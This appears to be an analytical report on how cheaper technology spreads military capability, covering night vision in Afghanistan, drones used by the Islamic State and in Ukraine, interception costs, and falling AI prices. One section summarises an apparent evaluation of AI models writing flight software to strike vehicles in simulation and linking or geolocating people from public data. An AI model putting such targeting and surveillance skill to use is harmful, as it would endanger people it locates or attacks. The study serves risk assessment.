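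The same rule required a licence for software that can raise a camera's frame rate above nine frames per second. Otherwise, a customer could legally buy a slow camera and speed it up later, which suggests that only a software setting limited the speed of some cameras. The limit probably did inconvenience buyers who wanted a ready-made sight for moving targets. But slow cameras could still detect warm bodies in the dark, and the limit did not bind manufacturers in other countries. Regulators have since tightened the rules for armed forces, which may need a licence even for slow cameras. In February 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted military buyers in a group of allied countries.

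### How the Taliban came to see in the dark

The best-documented case of night vision spreading to an armed group is in Afghanistan. Gibbons-Neff and Sukhanyar (2018), in *The Taliban Have Gone High-Tech. That Poses a Dilemma for the U.S.*, reported that Taliban fighters were increasingly attacking with night-vision goggles and lasers. American officials told the reporters that the fighters had stolen the equipment from Afghan and international troops or bought it on the black market.

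Between 2007 and 2012 the United States bought 7,157 night-vision devices for Afghan forces, and the Department of Defense Inspector General called for better tracking of them in *Accountability of Night Vision Devices Procured for the Afghan National Security Forces* (2012). In December 2017 the American command that supplied the Afghan forces found "a serious deficiency" in the records, according to Stars and Stripes' *Sensitive US military equipment given to local forces goes unaccounted for*. SIGAR, the US watchdog for spending on Afghan reconstruction, later published the fate of 48 devices that Afghan units had reported in the 2019 fiscal year. The enemy had captured 19 of them, and the units listed the other 29 as destroyed, damaged or lost. The number captured may have been higher, since inspectors could not visit units where the fighting was too dangerous.

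Army Times' *US weapons complicate Afghan war* (2017) adds corruption to battlefield losses as a way the Taliban got American equipment. It is harder to prove that they bought gear. The Taliban said that their commando force, the Red Unit, took its gear from captured police bases. Task & Purpose's *Taliban 'Red Unit' Commandos With M4s Killed Scores Of Afghan Troops* casts doubt on this, because the unit's goggles were Russian-built and its rifle sights probably came from Iran or Pakistan, while the Afghan government's elite forces used American equipment. If the goggles were Russian-built, American export controls never applied to them.

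In November 2017 the Red Unit attacked more than a dozen police posts in Kandahar and Farah provinces in one week. Afghan officials said Taliban fighters with night vision and an insider's help killed at least eight policemen in their sleep near the city of Farah, according to The War Zone's *Night Vision Goggle-Wearing Taliban Are Terrible News for Afghan and US Forces*. Afghan police rarely had night vision, so even a mediocre tube gave the attackers a large advantage.

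As night vision spread, it also exposed the American soldiers who relied on it. They aim at night with infrared lasers that the naked eye can't see, but almost any image intensifier makes the beam visible. A Taliban fighter with a cheap or old headset could therefore see where the Americans were pointing their rifles, even if export controls kept the best tubes out of his hands.

Gibbons-Neff and Sukhanyar also report that Taliban night attacks more than doubled from 2014 to 2017, according to an American military official. Night vision was only one of the changes in those years. Most foreign combat troops had left by the end of 2014, and Afghan forces were trying to hold territory from small, scattered checkpoints that would have been vulnerable even to attackers without night vision.

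### Why it took longer than GPS

Insurgents were making wide use of night vision about half a century after American troops took it to Vietnam. GPS spread faster, reaching hikers and anglers by 1995, the year the satellite system was completed. Part of the reason is that night vision had fewer civilian customers, which gave manufacturers less reason to develop cheap versions. Military buyers accounted for about 70% of American sales of night-vision and related sensors from 2001 to 2005, but only about 6% of the GPS equipment market in 1993.

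Hardware is also easier to withhold from particular users than a signal is. The Pentagon could use Selective Availability to make GPS less accurate for everyone with a civilian receiver, including its own soldiers, whereas an export official can refuse one customer's order for night-vision tubes without affecting other buyers.

The two night-vision technologies offer a rough test of how much the controls achieved. The same government restricted both, but foreign competitors broke into the market for uncooled thermal sensors within a few years of starting volume production, while only three manufacturers remained at the top end of the tube market by Exosens' count. The controls held up best where manufacturing was hardest, so they probably prolonged a lead that came from the difficulty of making tubes. Even for tubes, the controls depended on allies. Exosens advertises that its European tubes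 are free of American restrictions, and in March 2026 the US Army gave a binocular contract to Photonis Defense, according to Photonis' *Image intensifier tubes for Defense*.

Price arguably had little to do with the Taliban's night vision. At $3,000 a headset, equipping 500 commandos would have cost $1.5 million, which an organisation fighting a national war could probably find. The limiting factor was access to a seller, and theft removed the need for one. If only 1% of the 7,157 devices that the Pentagon had bought by 2012 went missing, the Taliban could have gained about 70, enough to make a difference to a unit of several hundred fighters. In the decision rule, a captured headset has a price of zero, and the risk of taking it counts instead.

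Price can still affect how many devices there are to capture. The Pentagon responded to the night attacks by starting to send those older $3,000 headsets to regular Afghan army units, which had mostly gone without them. Equipment at ten times the price would have gone out more slowly, and each headset that reached a remote checkpoint was one more the Taliban could capture.

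## Commercial drones: who gained from cheap aircraft

The Taliban had to steal night-vision equipment or buy it illegally, but the Islamic State, the armed group that seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, could order its aircraft online. By then a camera drone cost about as much as a laptop, and shops had little reason to ask customers why they wanted one.

### Phones made drones cheap

Most small drones are quadcopters, which have four propellers and no rudder or flaps. A quadcopter stays level only because a small computer reads motion sensors and adjusts each motor's speed many times a second. Smartphones needed nearly the same parts: motion sensors, camera chips, radios, fast processors and light lithium batteries. Phone makers bought these parts by the hundreds of millions, which pushed prices down before many people wanted a drone. GPS chips, which were already cheap, let the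 aircraft hover in one place.

The French company Parrot sold a quadcopter for $299 in 2010, but it was close to a toy and could not fly far from the phone controlling it. DJI, the Chinese company that came to dominate the market, launched its first Phantom in 2013 for $679 without a camera. A version with a stabilised camera followed in 2014 for $1,299. In 2019 DJI's Mavic Mini did much the same job for $399, a fall of about 21% a year from the 2014 price. The DJI Neo cost $199 in 2024, though the basic version, flown from a phone, stays within about 50 metres of its owner. These are launch prices for different models, so they only roughly track the price of a fixed capability.

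Phone buyers paid for most of the learning that made drone parts cheaper, so a government that restricted drone sales in 2012 would hardly have slowed the fall in part prices. It could have made complete aircraft harder to buy, but hobbyists were already assembling their own.

Armed forces had been flying drones for decades. According to Horowitz and Kahn's *First Ukraine, Now Iran* (2026), the large models that stay up for long periods at medium or high altitude cost millions of dollars each, before running costs. A $1,000 quadcopter can't replace one, since it flies for less than half an hour and carries very little. But it can show a commander what is behind the next row of buildings, a job that Horowitz and Kahn say earlier armies gave to the cavalry. This smaller capability is what became cheap, and it was enough for many armed groups.

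### The Islamic State's online orders

In a 2016 study, Don Rassler of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, found that groups as different as the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda and Colombia's FARC guerrillas had tried to use commercial drones. None of them did so on a large scale. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) examines how the Islamic State managed it.

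In October 2016 a drone with a bomb hidden inside killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. By the spring of 2017, when Iraqi forces were fighting to retake Mosul, the Islamic State was carrying out 60 to more than 100 aerial bombings a month in Iraq and Syria. General Raymond Thomas, the head of US Special Operations Command, described a day when 70 drones flew and the Iraqi offensive nearly stopped. At one point 12 were overhead, and the troops had only small arms to shoot at them.

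The bombs were small, and military officials believed they killed more than a dozen people in all. Rassler puts the number of injured in the dozens, but that may be too low, because a surgeon in Mosul estimated in February 2017 that his hospital alone was receiving at least ten drone casualties a day. Much of the effect was fear. One resident said people could not leave the house without constantly checking the sky.

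The Islamic State bought drones and components from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Court records from an American terrorism case describe one buying network, which two Bangladeshi brothers ran through technology firms in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain. On a single day in March 2015, one brother placed the same $1,376 order 12 times with one company, for delivery to a Turkish city about an hour's drive from territory the group held. The purchases appear to have been legal. Conflict Armament Research, which investigates the sources of weapons found in war zones, traced nine captured drones to seven other retailers. One of the nine was bought from an Indian website in August 2016 and activated in November, apparently in Britain, before it turned up in northern Iraq.

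Financial records from Mosul suggest that Islamic State spent thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment. The Pentagon responded with a $700 million crash programme. At $10,000 a month, that sum would have covered the group's equipment for more than 5,800 years. The Pentagon was also preparing for drones from Iran, China and others, but the comparison still shows how much more a defender may have to spend.

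Observers reported only seven Islamic State drone sightings in September 2017. Drones had not become more expensive. The pursuit of suppliers also explains little of the decline, because one brother died in an American strike in December 2015, before the group's bombing campaign began, and Spanish police arrested the other on 22 September 2017, when it was nearly over. Between those dates, the group lost Mosul and its workshops there. American aircraft destroyed drone depots and pilot schools and killed eight commanders who, according to the military, were responsible for obtaining, arming and distributing drones. Allied troops also received equipment for disabling drones in flight.

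Unlike a seller of night-vision tubes, DJI could change its products after selling them. It programmed its drones not to fly over large parts of Iraq and Syria. From May 2017 it also required owners to log in. If they didn't, their drones lost live video and could fly no more than 50 metres away. It is unclear how much these limits hampered the Islamic State, since the group also built its own aircraft and a good programmer could probably have removed them.

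Low prices made the programme possible, since no insurgent group could have lost million-dollar aircraft at that rate. The open market mattered at least as much, because a group that could afford a military drone would still have needed a government willing to supply one. But the Islamic State also had captured factories, a stock of explosives, trained pilots and a bureaucracy with checklists for each flight. Few of the other groups that could buy the same quadcopters had these resources. Stratfor's *When Drones Attack*, a commentary on Rassler's findings, identifies munitions as the limiting factor, because groups had so far relied on military explosives that are hard to obtain or copy. This would help to explain why, when Rassler wrote, nobody linked to the Islamic State had used an armed drone in the West.

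### Millions of drones in Ukraine

Ukrainian volunteers began adapting commercial drones for combat after Russia first invaded in 2014. Peterson counts seven Ukrainian drone manufacturers in 2022 and at least 500 in 2026, and puts annual capacity at about 5,000 drones in 2022 and a projected 7 million in 2026 (*Six Key Lessons from Ukraine's Drone War*, 2026). In July 2026, President Zelensky said Ukraine produces 10 million drones a year and that he wanted 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026).

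Government purchases are on a similar scale. The defence ministry's buying agency received almost 3.7 times as many drones from January to early October 2026 as in the same months of 2025 (Powers 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*). Ukraine set aside about €30 billion to buy 9 million drones in 2026 (Kryzhanivska 2026, *Ukraine Drone Brief*). That averages about €3,300 each, but the total probably includes both small short-range drones and long-range ones that cost many times more.

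The cheapest attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) models, which pilots fly while wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. Hobbyists originally raced them. Chiu (2026) reported an extreme case in *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone*. The $400 covers only the drone that succeeded, but even 1,000 attempts would have cost $400,000, or about 2% of the helicopter's price.

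Routine use is better evidence. *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (KSE Institute, Kyiv School of Economics, 2025) reports that drones engaged 80–85% of frontline targets by 2025 and made at least 215,000 strikes that summer. Peterson cites figures that a Ukrainian drone operator published for one sector in February 2026. Artillery units there had a targeting efficiency of roughly 0.5% to 1.5%, compared with 50% to 60% for FPV units. If efficiency means hits per shot, 100 hits would take about 10,000 shells or 180 drones. The operator may be biased toward drones, but the gap is very large.

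A drone with a lower unit price can cost more per hit. If a $400 drone hits half the time, each hit costs $800 on average, while a $300 drone that hits one time in five costs $1,500 per hit. Militarnyi's *Cheap Is Not a Strategy* (2026), an opinion piece by Artem Veselov, also criticizes manufacturers and buyers who think mostly about unit price.

Russia has scaled up too, mainly with the Geran, its version of Iran's Shahed-136. The Geran flies up to 2,000 kilometres and explodes on its target. Russia launched 948 long-range attack drones at Ukraine on one night in March 2026, more than the 917 it launched in the first six months of 2023.

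Peterson names Myanmar, Colombia, Mexico, Gaza, Lebanon and Iraq among the places where tactics and technologies from Ukraine have already appeared. The reports Peterson cites from spring 2026 include a drone attack on Colombian soldiers and an FPV attack on an American base in Iraq. Because the list doesn't count attacks, it can't show how fast non-state use is growing. All of these places have armed groups that already possess weapons. As in the Islamic State's case, cheap aircraft have so far been most useful to groups that were already fighting.

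### What it costs to shoot one down

The cost-exchange ratio compares what the two sides spend:

cost-exchange ratio = defender's cost per interception ÷ attacker's cost per drone

When the ratio of interceptor price to drone price is above 1, the defender spends more to stop each drone than the attacker spent on it. Horowitz and Kahn give prices from the 2026 war in which Iran fired thousands of drones at Israel, American bases and other countries in the region. A Shahed drone costs $20,000 to $50,000, and they use $35,000 as a typical figure. An advanced Patriot interceptor missile costs about $4 million, so the ratio is $4,000,000 ÷ $35,000, or about 114. It ranges from 80 for the most expensive Shahed to 200 for the cheapest.

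This assumes that every Patriot hits. If only half hit, each interception takes two missiles on average and the ratio doubles. The table also includes the Coyote, a cheaper American interceptor, and Ukraine's interceptor drones, which Peterson puts at $1,000 to $3,000.

| Interceptor | Cost per shot | Ratio if every shot hits | Ratio if half hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4,000,000 | 114 | 229 |
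| Coyote | $125,000 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $2,000 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Spending $4 million to stop a cheap drone is worthwhile if it saves a power station worth $500 million. The cost ratio matters over a long campaign, in which the defender may run out of money or missiles first. Lockheed Martin made only about 600 Patriot interceptors in 2025. By 2 March 2026, within days of the war's start, the United Arab Emirates alone had reported 689 incoming drones.

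In Ukraine, defenders can often shoot down up to 80% of a barrage. At that rate, an attacker using $35,000 drones pays about $175,000 for each one that gets through. That is still not much compared with what the defender can lose when a drone hits a refinery or a radar.

Ukraine reversed the cost ratio by making its defences cheap too. By April 2026, interceptor drones accounted for about 70% of the Gerans Ukraine brought down, according to its military, and Zelensky said in March that the country could make about 2,000 interceptors a day. Russia has responded with a faster, jet-powered Geran that is harder to catch and presumably more expensive. Zelensky said Russian documents obtained by Ukrainian intelligence set aside $12 billion for jet-powered drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*). If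 that spending goes ahead, Russian attacks will become more expensive even as the parts get cheaper.

### What money doesn't buy

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that two things limit who adopts a new way of fighting. One is financial intensity, or how much adoption costs. The other is organisational capital, roughly an organisation's capacity to change how it recruits, trains and makes decisions. He calls this adoption-capacity theory.

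Aircraft carriers required a great deal of money and reorganisation, and most navies gave up on them and turned to submarines and anti-ship missiles. Nuclear weapons required enormous sums but less reorganisation. Suicide bombing needed hardly any money, but its low price did not lead every terrorist group to adopt it. Al-Qaeda used it, while the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not. Horowitz argues that older groups with established methods found the change too hard.

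Organisational capital is difficult to measure, so it can be used to explain any case after the fact. Horowitz used a terrorist group's age as a stand-in for its flexibility. Critics in an exchange on H-Diplo, a forum for historians and political scientists, argued that size would be a better measure. The Islamic State fits neither measure well. It was a large organisation with a lot of paperwork, yet Rassler attributes much of the speed of its drone programme to its centralised bureaucracy. Perhaps the number of people who can veto a change matters more than age or size.

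Ukraine fits Horowitz's theory well. Russia had the larger military budget and could buy the same parts, yet its armed forces initially lagged in using small drones. By 2022, Ukrainian soldiers and volunteer engineers had spent eight years experimenting and changing designs together. A design can be out of date within weeks, and most Ukrainian developers now send technicians to the front to collect complaints and make upgrades. Skilled pilots are still scarce. Peterson compares the touch an FPV pilot needs to playing the piano, and Ukrainian units excuse their best pilots from all other duties.

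Other sceptics, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, argued in 2016 that armed drones need so much support, especially for command and communications, that only rich and militarily powerful states could use them well. This is true of large drones flown by satellite link, but a small quadcopter needs little more than a radio and a charged battery. A cheap drone can still depend on an expensive network whose owner can restrict it. Ukraine rents some of its infrastructure, and in November 2026 Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, extended speed restrictions to all Ukrainian-held territory and areas along the front. According to Kryzhanivska, every mission relying on the service had reportedly failed after three days.

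Both Gillis also co-wrote *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022), which studied the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. It describes air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding, in which each side can probably destroy whatever it can see. Drones are vulnerable too, since air defences can shoot them down and electronic warfare can disrupt them. Azerbaijan's drones did great damage in 2020, but Turkey also supplied electronic warfare units, skilled troops and, by some accounts, commanders. In the decisive battle, for the city of Shusha, fog kept the drones away and about 400 special forces soldiers fought through the streets. Armenia, the weaker side, resorted to ballistic missiles instead of the supposedly cheap and effective drones.

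Calcara and colleagues studied only large drones that cost millions of dollars. Their argument is weaker for small drones because it assumes that armies cannot easily bear losses, and an army can lose half its $400 drones and keep fighting. Jamming remains an obstacle, but Russia and Ukraine now also fly drones controlled through long fibre-optic cables, which jammers cannot affect. The paper's warning that drones alone would not overcome Ukraine's inferiority in conventional forces has proved more accurate, since Ukraine also relies on artillery, air defence and foreign aid.

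Horowitz's view of drones has changed with the technology. In 2016 Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann judged in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* that drones would rarely be "winning weapons" because they were vulnerable to air defences. Ten years later Horowitz and Kahn described a new era of "precise mass", in which armies use cheap, accurate weapons in very large numbers. The two views are compatible if the earlier one applies to expensive drones in small numbers.

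The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* cites Amos Fox's argument that drones have proved strategically irrelevant in Ukraine and Gaza because they cannot take or hold ground. Zelensky claimed in April 2026 that aerial and ground drones had captured a Russian position without infantry, which would be a small exception. But artillery cannot hold ground either, and it is not generally considered irrelevant.

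Cheap drones made the Islamic State more frightening for a few months and gave Ukraine much of its firepower. Ukraine gained more because it could reorganise its army and industry around them. A small group can still do harm with drones without that reorganisation, but it benefits much less from their low price.

### AI and the missing engineers

If skill is what small groups lack, AI models could matter more than another fall in the price of aircraft. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested part of this in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). Each model received a written brief, a simulated quadcopter in windy conditions and a fixed number of test flights, usually 12. It wrote flight software, saw the results of each flight and revised its work without human help. Anthropic tested four of its own models and Kimi K3,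 a Chinese open-weight model.

| Share of simulated flights that succeeded | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a parked, easily visible vehicle | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Hitting a vehicle, all nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Dropping a load within 5 metres of a moving target | 76% | 77% | 69% | 53% | under half |

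Performance fell sharply as the tasks became more realistic, and no model succeeded consistently on the hardest vehicle settings. A third test measured navigation when the GPS signal was missing or false. Without a signal, Opus 5 got within five metres of its destination on about a third of flights, while Kimi K3 ended up more than 100 metres away. No model coped with the most aggressive false signals.

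Anthropic also tested models on the work of intelligence analysts. In one test, models had to identify which invented social media accounts belonged to the same person. A typical case contained about 37,000 words, which would take an analyst two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview finished its assessment in about 11 minutes. In another test, models guessed where real photographs had been taken. Mythos Preview's median error was 37 kilometres, compared with 151 for the best players of the online game GeoGuessr, although the players saw different images. Using only a week of old, anonymised tweets and a search tool, at least one model placed 8% of 1,697 users within a kilometre of their presumed home. Anthropic attributed some of these results to luck.

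Anthropic's reasoning here resembles Justice Alito's in the GPS tracking case. A lot of the data needed for this kind of targeting is already public or for sale, so much of people's protection comes from the cost of hiring analysts to read it. Software that reads the data removes that cost.

The flight tests are weaker evidence about real attacks, because they took place entirely in simulation and Anthropic did not measure uplift. Anthropic regards the scores as a lower bound, since a motivated person would also have the internet, ready-made software and a real aircraft to test. It has separately found people misusing its models for drone work. But it expects materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important limit for now, and flight software does not provide the explosives that most groups trying to copy the Islamic State have lacked.

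Anthropic also did not report what each attempt cost. It measured success within a fixed number of flights, which is enough to rank the models but not to determine who could afford the result. Kimi K3 did far worse than Opus 5 at hitting vehicles, but its weights are open, so its developer cannot block misuse the way Anthropic tries to with its own models.

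## What the price data for AI show

Anthropic's flight tests ranked models by skill but did not include the cost of an attempt. Several researchers have priced more ordinary tests of AI, such as science exams, maths problems and software bugs. Their estimates of how fast the price of a fixed capability falls range from twofold to 900-fold a year, and much of the variation comes from differences in what they counted as the price.

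To measure how fast AI prices fall, an analyst picks a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) and a score on it, then finds the cheapest model that reaches that score at each date. The analyst fits a straight line to those prices on a scale where equal distances mean equal percentage changes. The slope of the line gives the rate of decline.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, did this for six benchmarks in March 2025. One was GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions at PhD level, on which GPT-4 scored 33%. These models each set a new low price for matching GPT-4:

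| Release date | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The price fell by a factor of about 27 a year if only the first and last prices are compared. Epoch AI's fitted line, which uses all six prices and runs from $53 down to 8 cents, gives a factor of 40 a year. The capability in this example is modest, since each question has four options and guessing gets 25%.

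Prices fell most slowly, ninefold a year, for short programming exercises at the level of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fell fastest, about 900-fold a year, for the same science questions at the level of the later GPT-4o. That price dropped 62-fold in seven months, from $7.50 to $0.12, and the 900-fold figure comes from extending the fitted line to a full year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were all recent and might not last.

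### Counting tokens as well as their price

These are prices per token, but users care what a finished job costs. An attempt costs the price per token times the number of tokens the model uses, and dividing by the success rate gives the cost per success. A model that is half the price per token but writes ten times as many tokens costs five times as much per attempt. This mattered more after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI acknowledged in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that its 2025 estimate did not account for reasoning models and so was not ideal evidence.

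Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, priced whole benchmark runs instead. They took token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from old copies of the website of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, and used the lowest price any provider offered. To get the cost of each run, they multiplied that price by the number of tokens the model had used on the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's records. They added a new data point whenever a model's price changed, so GPQA Diamond has 138 points from 93 models. SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, has only 21 points from 19 models.

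They then fitted this equation for each benchmark:

log(cost of run) = β0 + β1·logit(score) + β2·t + error

Here t is time in years and logit(score) is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). The logit stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts for nearly four times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%. Because the equation includes the score, β2 measures how the price changes over time for the same performance. A β2 of −1.67, for example, means that the price of a given score falls to 19% of its previous level each year, a 5.3-fold drop.

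The main estimates leave out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, because a sensible buyer would not choose it.

| Benchmark | Data points | Fall per year | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 53 | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME (competition maths) | 42 | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 13 | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 |

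Gundlach and colleagues summarise the fall in price as a factor of five to ten a year. The halving time in months is 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln f, where f is the yearly factor, so the price halves every 5.2 months at a factor of five and every 3.6 months at a factor of ten. The software result is much less certain, and they say the data are consistent with no progress.

They give three reasons why their estimate is lower than Epoch AI's. They count whole runs, which captures the extra tokens that newer models use. Their data start in April 2024, so they miss the first years of the market, when prices may have dropped unusually fast. They also had almost ten times as many models per benchmark, so each trend depends less on a few releases.

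### Where the savings come from

Prices for open-weight models help to separate the effect of better technology from that of thinner profit margins. Anyone can host an open-weight model and sell access to it, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. On the science and maths benchmarks, the cost of reaching a given score with open-weight models fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year. Gundlach and colleagues divided that by 1.4, their estimate of the yearly gain from cheaper chips, and attributed the remaining factor of about three to better algorithms, a term they use broadly to include better training data and distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one).

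On the maths benchmark, better algorithms account for a factor of 3.3, cheaper chips for 1.4, and the gap between open-weight models and the whole market for about 2.5. Their product is the 11.7 in the table. Gundlach and colleagues interpret the last factor as competition cutting into profit margins. On the science questions the same gap is about 1.2, so the share they attribute to competition depends heavily on the benchmark.

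*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) also finds that software mattered much more than hardware, and dates a change in the market to May 2024. That month OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens, against $30 for the original GPT-4, and the Chinese company DeepSeek entered at $0.14. In early 2025 DeepSeek charged $0.55 for its reasoning model while OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du argues that OpenAI's price must have reflected market power, since DeepSeek could hardly have sold at $0.55 if reasoning models were inherently expensive to run.

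The strongest models also got cheaper much faster than the weakest. Gundlach and colleagues sorted models by their GPQA Diamond score and found that the price of the top band fell by a factor of 31 per year, halving about every 2.4 months. The price of the bottom band fell by a factor of 1.7 per year, halving about every 16 months. So high prices stop limiting access to newly reached capabilities soonest, and a threat model that applies one average rate to everything will underestimate how fast new capabilities get cheaper and overestimate it for old ones.

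### The best models cost more to run

Gundlach and colleagues found the opposite trend for record-holding models: the cost of running the model with the top score on a benchmark rose three- to 18-fold a year. These rates are rough because only five to seven models held the record on each benchmark, but a rise makes sense. If tokens get ten times cheaper and a slightly better score takes 100 times as many of them, the record costs ten times as much to reach. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running one version of its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

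Some of the apparent progress therefore comes from extra spending. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the run constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast. Spending explained much less of the improvement on the maths and software benchmarks. They also warn that only a few well-funded users may be able to afford the best models in future, whereas many consumers could still use them when the paper appeared.

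The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has argued that high running costs will persist. Developers now rely on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good answers, and Ord thinks it helps mainly by teaching models to use longer chains of reasoning. Longer reasoning uses more tokens for each question. A developer can spread the cost of training over millions of users, but it pays for inference, the running of the model, with each use.

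Ord's numbers come from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. The model's score on competition maths rose from about 20% to about 80% when it used 100 times more computing to answer, and from about 33% to about 66% when it had 100 times more reinforcement learning. The second gain is about half the first, so matching the first by training alone would take roughly 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as much reinforcement learning. Developers would therefore have to make much of their progress by spending more on each answer.

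Epoch AI replied in February 2026. It agreed that hard tasks often need many steps, which someone has to pay for each time, but disputed that the price stays high, because small models learn to do what large ones did, engineers find cheaper ways to serve each token, chips improve, and newer models often reason more concisely. Its example was FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult maths problems. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December GPT-5.2 needed about five million. GPT-5.2 cost about three times as much per token, but the run still cost roughly a third as much, and a threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to about a fivefold fall in a year.

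Epoch AI also doubted the 10,000-fold estimate. OpenAI's charts show few data points, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from their horizontal axes. Other research found that a better training algorithm could more than double the slope.

Much of the disagreement is about which models to follow. Ord looked at the best models when they were released, while Epoch AI looked at how the price of matching their performance changed afterwards. Ord's point matters for who gets a dangerous capability first, since a high price at launch would keep out actors with small budgets, and Epoch AI's matters for how long those actors are kept out. Epoch AI imagined an AI that can copy the web interface of a complicated economic model for $50,000. After two years, the job would cost $500 if the price fell tenfold a year, $2,000 if it fell fivefold a year, and about $17,000 if it fell by a factor of 1.7 a year,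 the rate Gundlach and colleagues found for weak models.

### Prices in 2026

Epoch AI returned to the question in September 2026, this time counting tokens, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). The paper tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks covering maths, science and games of skill. That cost fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a new OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for an average of $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

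A 13-fold fall in AI prices over one year is a 92% drop, compared with about 21% for DJI's camera drones. Roodman and Bye put AI's rate of decline at four times that of DNA sequencing and 18 times that of lithium batteries.

The price of a given score also falls more slowly over time. When a model first reaches a score, the price of that score falls 66% a quarter, equivalent to a 75-fold drop over a year. Two years later, it falls 32% a quarter, equivalent to a 4.7-fold drop over a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until rivals catch up. This fits the gap that Gundlach and colleagues found between strong and weak models.

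According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices within six weeks that summer. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, and Latent Space, an AI newsletter, judged that the company had undercut even open-weight models on cost per task, provided that Artificial Analysis's measure of that cost reflects real work. Fortune (2026) reported that prices fell partly because labs were forced to cut them and partly because customers switched to cheaper, simpler models. The drop in what customers pay therefore overstates how much cheaper any one capability became.

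Other measures show much slower falls. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, matched 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models with the models' benchmark scores and built a price index like those statisticians use for software. Prices of existing models fell only about 10% a year, but quality-adjusted prices fell 52% a year. Du sorted list prices into tiers without tracking any fixed capability, and found that economy models halved in price every 1.1 years and mid-range models every 1.55 years. Flagships showed no clear trend, but Du defined the tiers partly by price, so a flagship that became cheap enough would leave the category.

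| What the researchers priced | Period | Change per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A token, at a fixed benchmark score | 2021–2025 | 9 to 900 times cheaper | 3.8 to 1.2 months |
| A benchmark run, at a fixed score | 2024–2025 | 5 to 10 times cheaper | 5.2 to 3.6 months |
| A benchmark question, at a fixed score | 2023–2026 | 13 times cheaper | 3.2 months |
| Posted prices, adjusted for quality | 2025–2026 | 2.1 times cheaper | 11 months |
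| A token from an economy model | 2020–2026 | 1.9 times cheaper | 13 months |
| A benchmark run with the best model available | 2024–2025 | 3 to 18 times dearer | Doubles in 7.6 to 2.9 months |

Roodman and Bye's buyer always takes the cheapest option, while Zhu's index covers a whole market in which many models are poor value. That probably explains part of the gap between their results, since Gundlach and colleagues also found price falls almost half as large when they included every model. Someone looking for an affordable way to do harm is likely to take the cheapest option too.

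Zhu also found that the buyer's price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. The price of a fixed score can still keep dropping if customers keep moving to models that reason for longer. But a 13-fold fall in price on exam questions may not mean an equal fall in what an attacker would pay for a finished job.

### Training a model, or running one at home

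Frontier training is getting more expensive too. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the cost doubles about every 6.6 months.

The cost of training a model to match an older one is falling at an uncertain rate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that the computing needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year between 2023 and 2025. An earlier estimate for 2012 to 2023, which left out the later stages of training, was about a factor of three per year. The 2025 paper's rates for individual score levels ranged from about two to about 30,000 times a year, so its central figure is rough. Some of the saving also depends on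 a stronger model already existing, because developers can train a cheap copy on its output.

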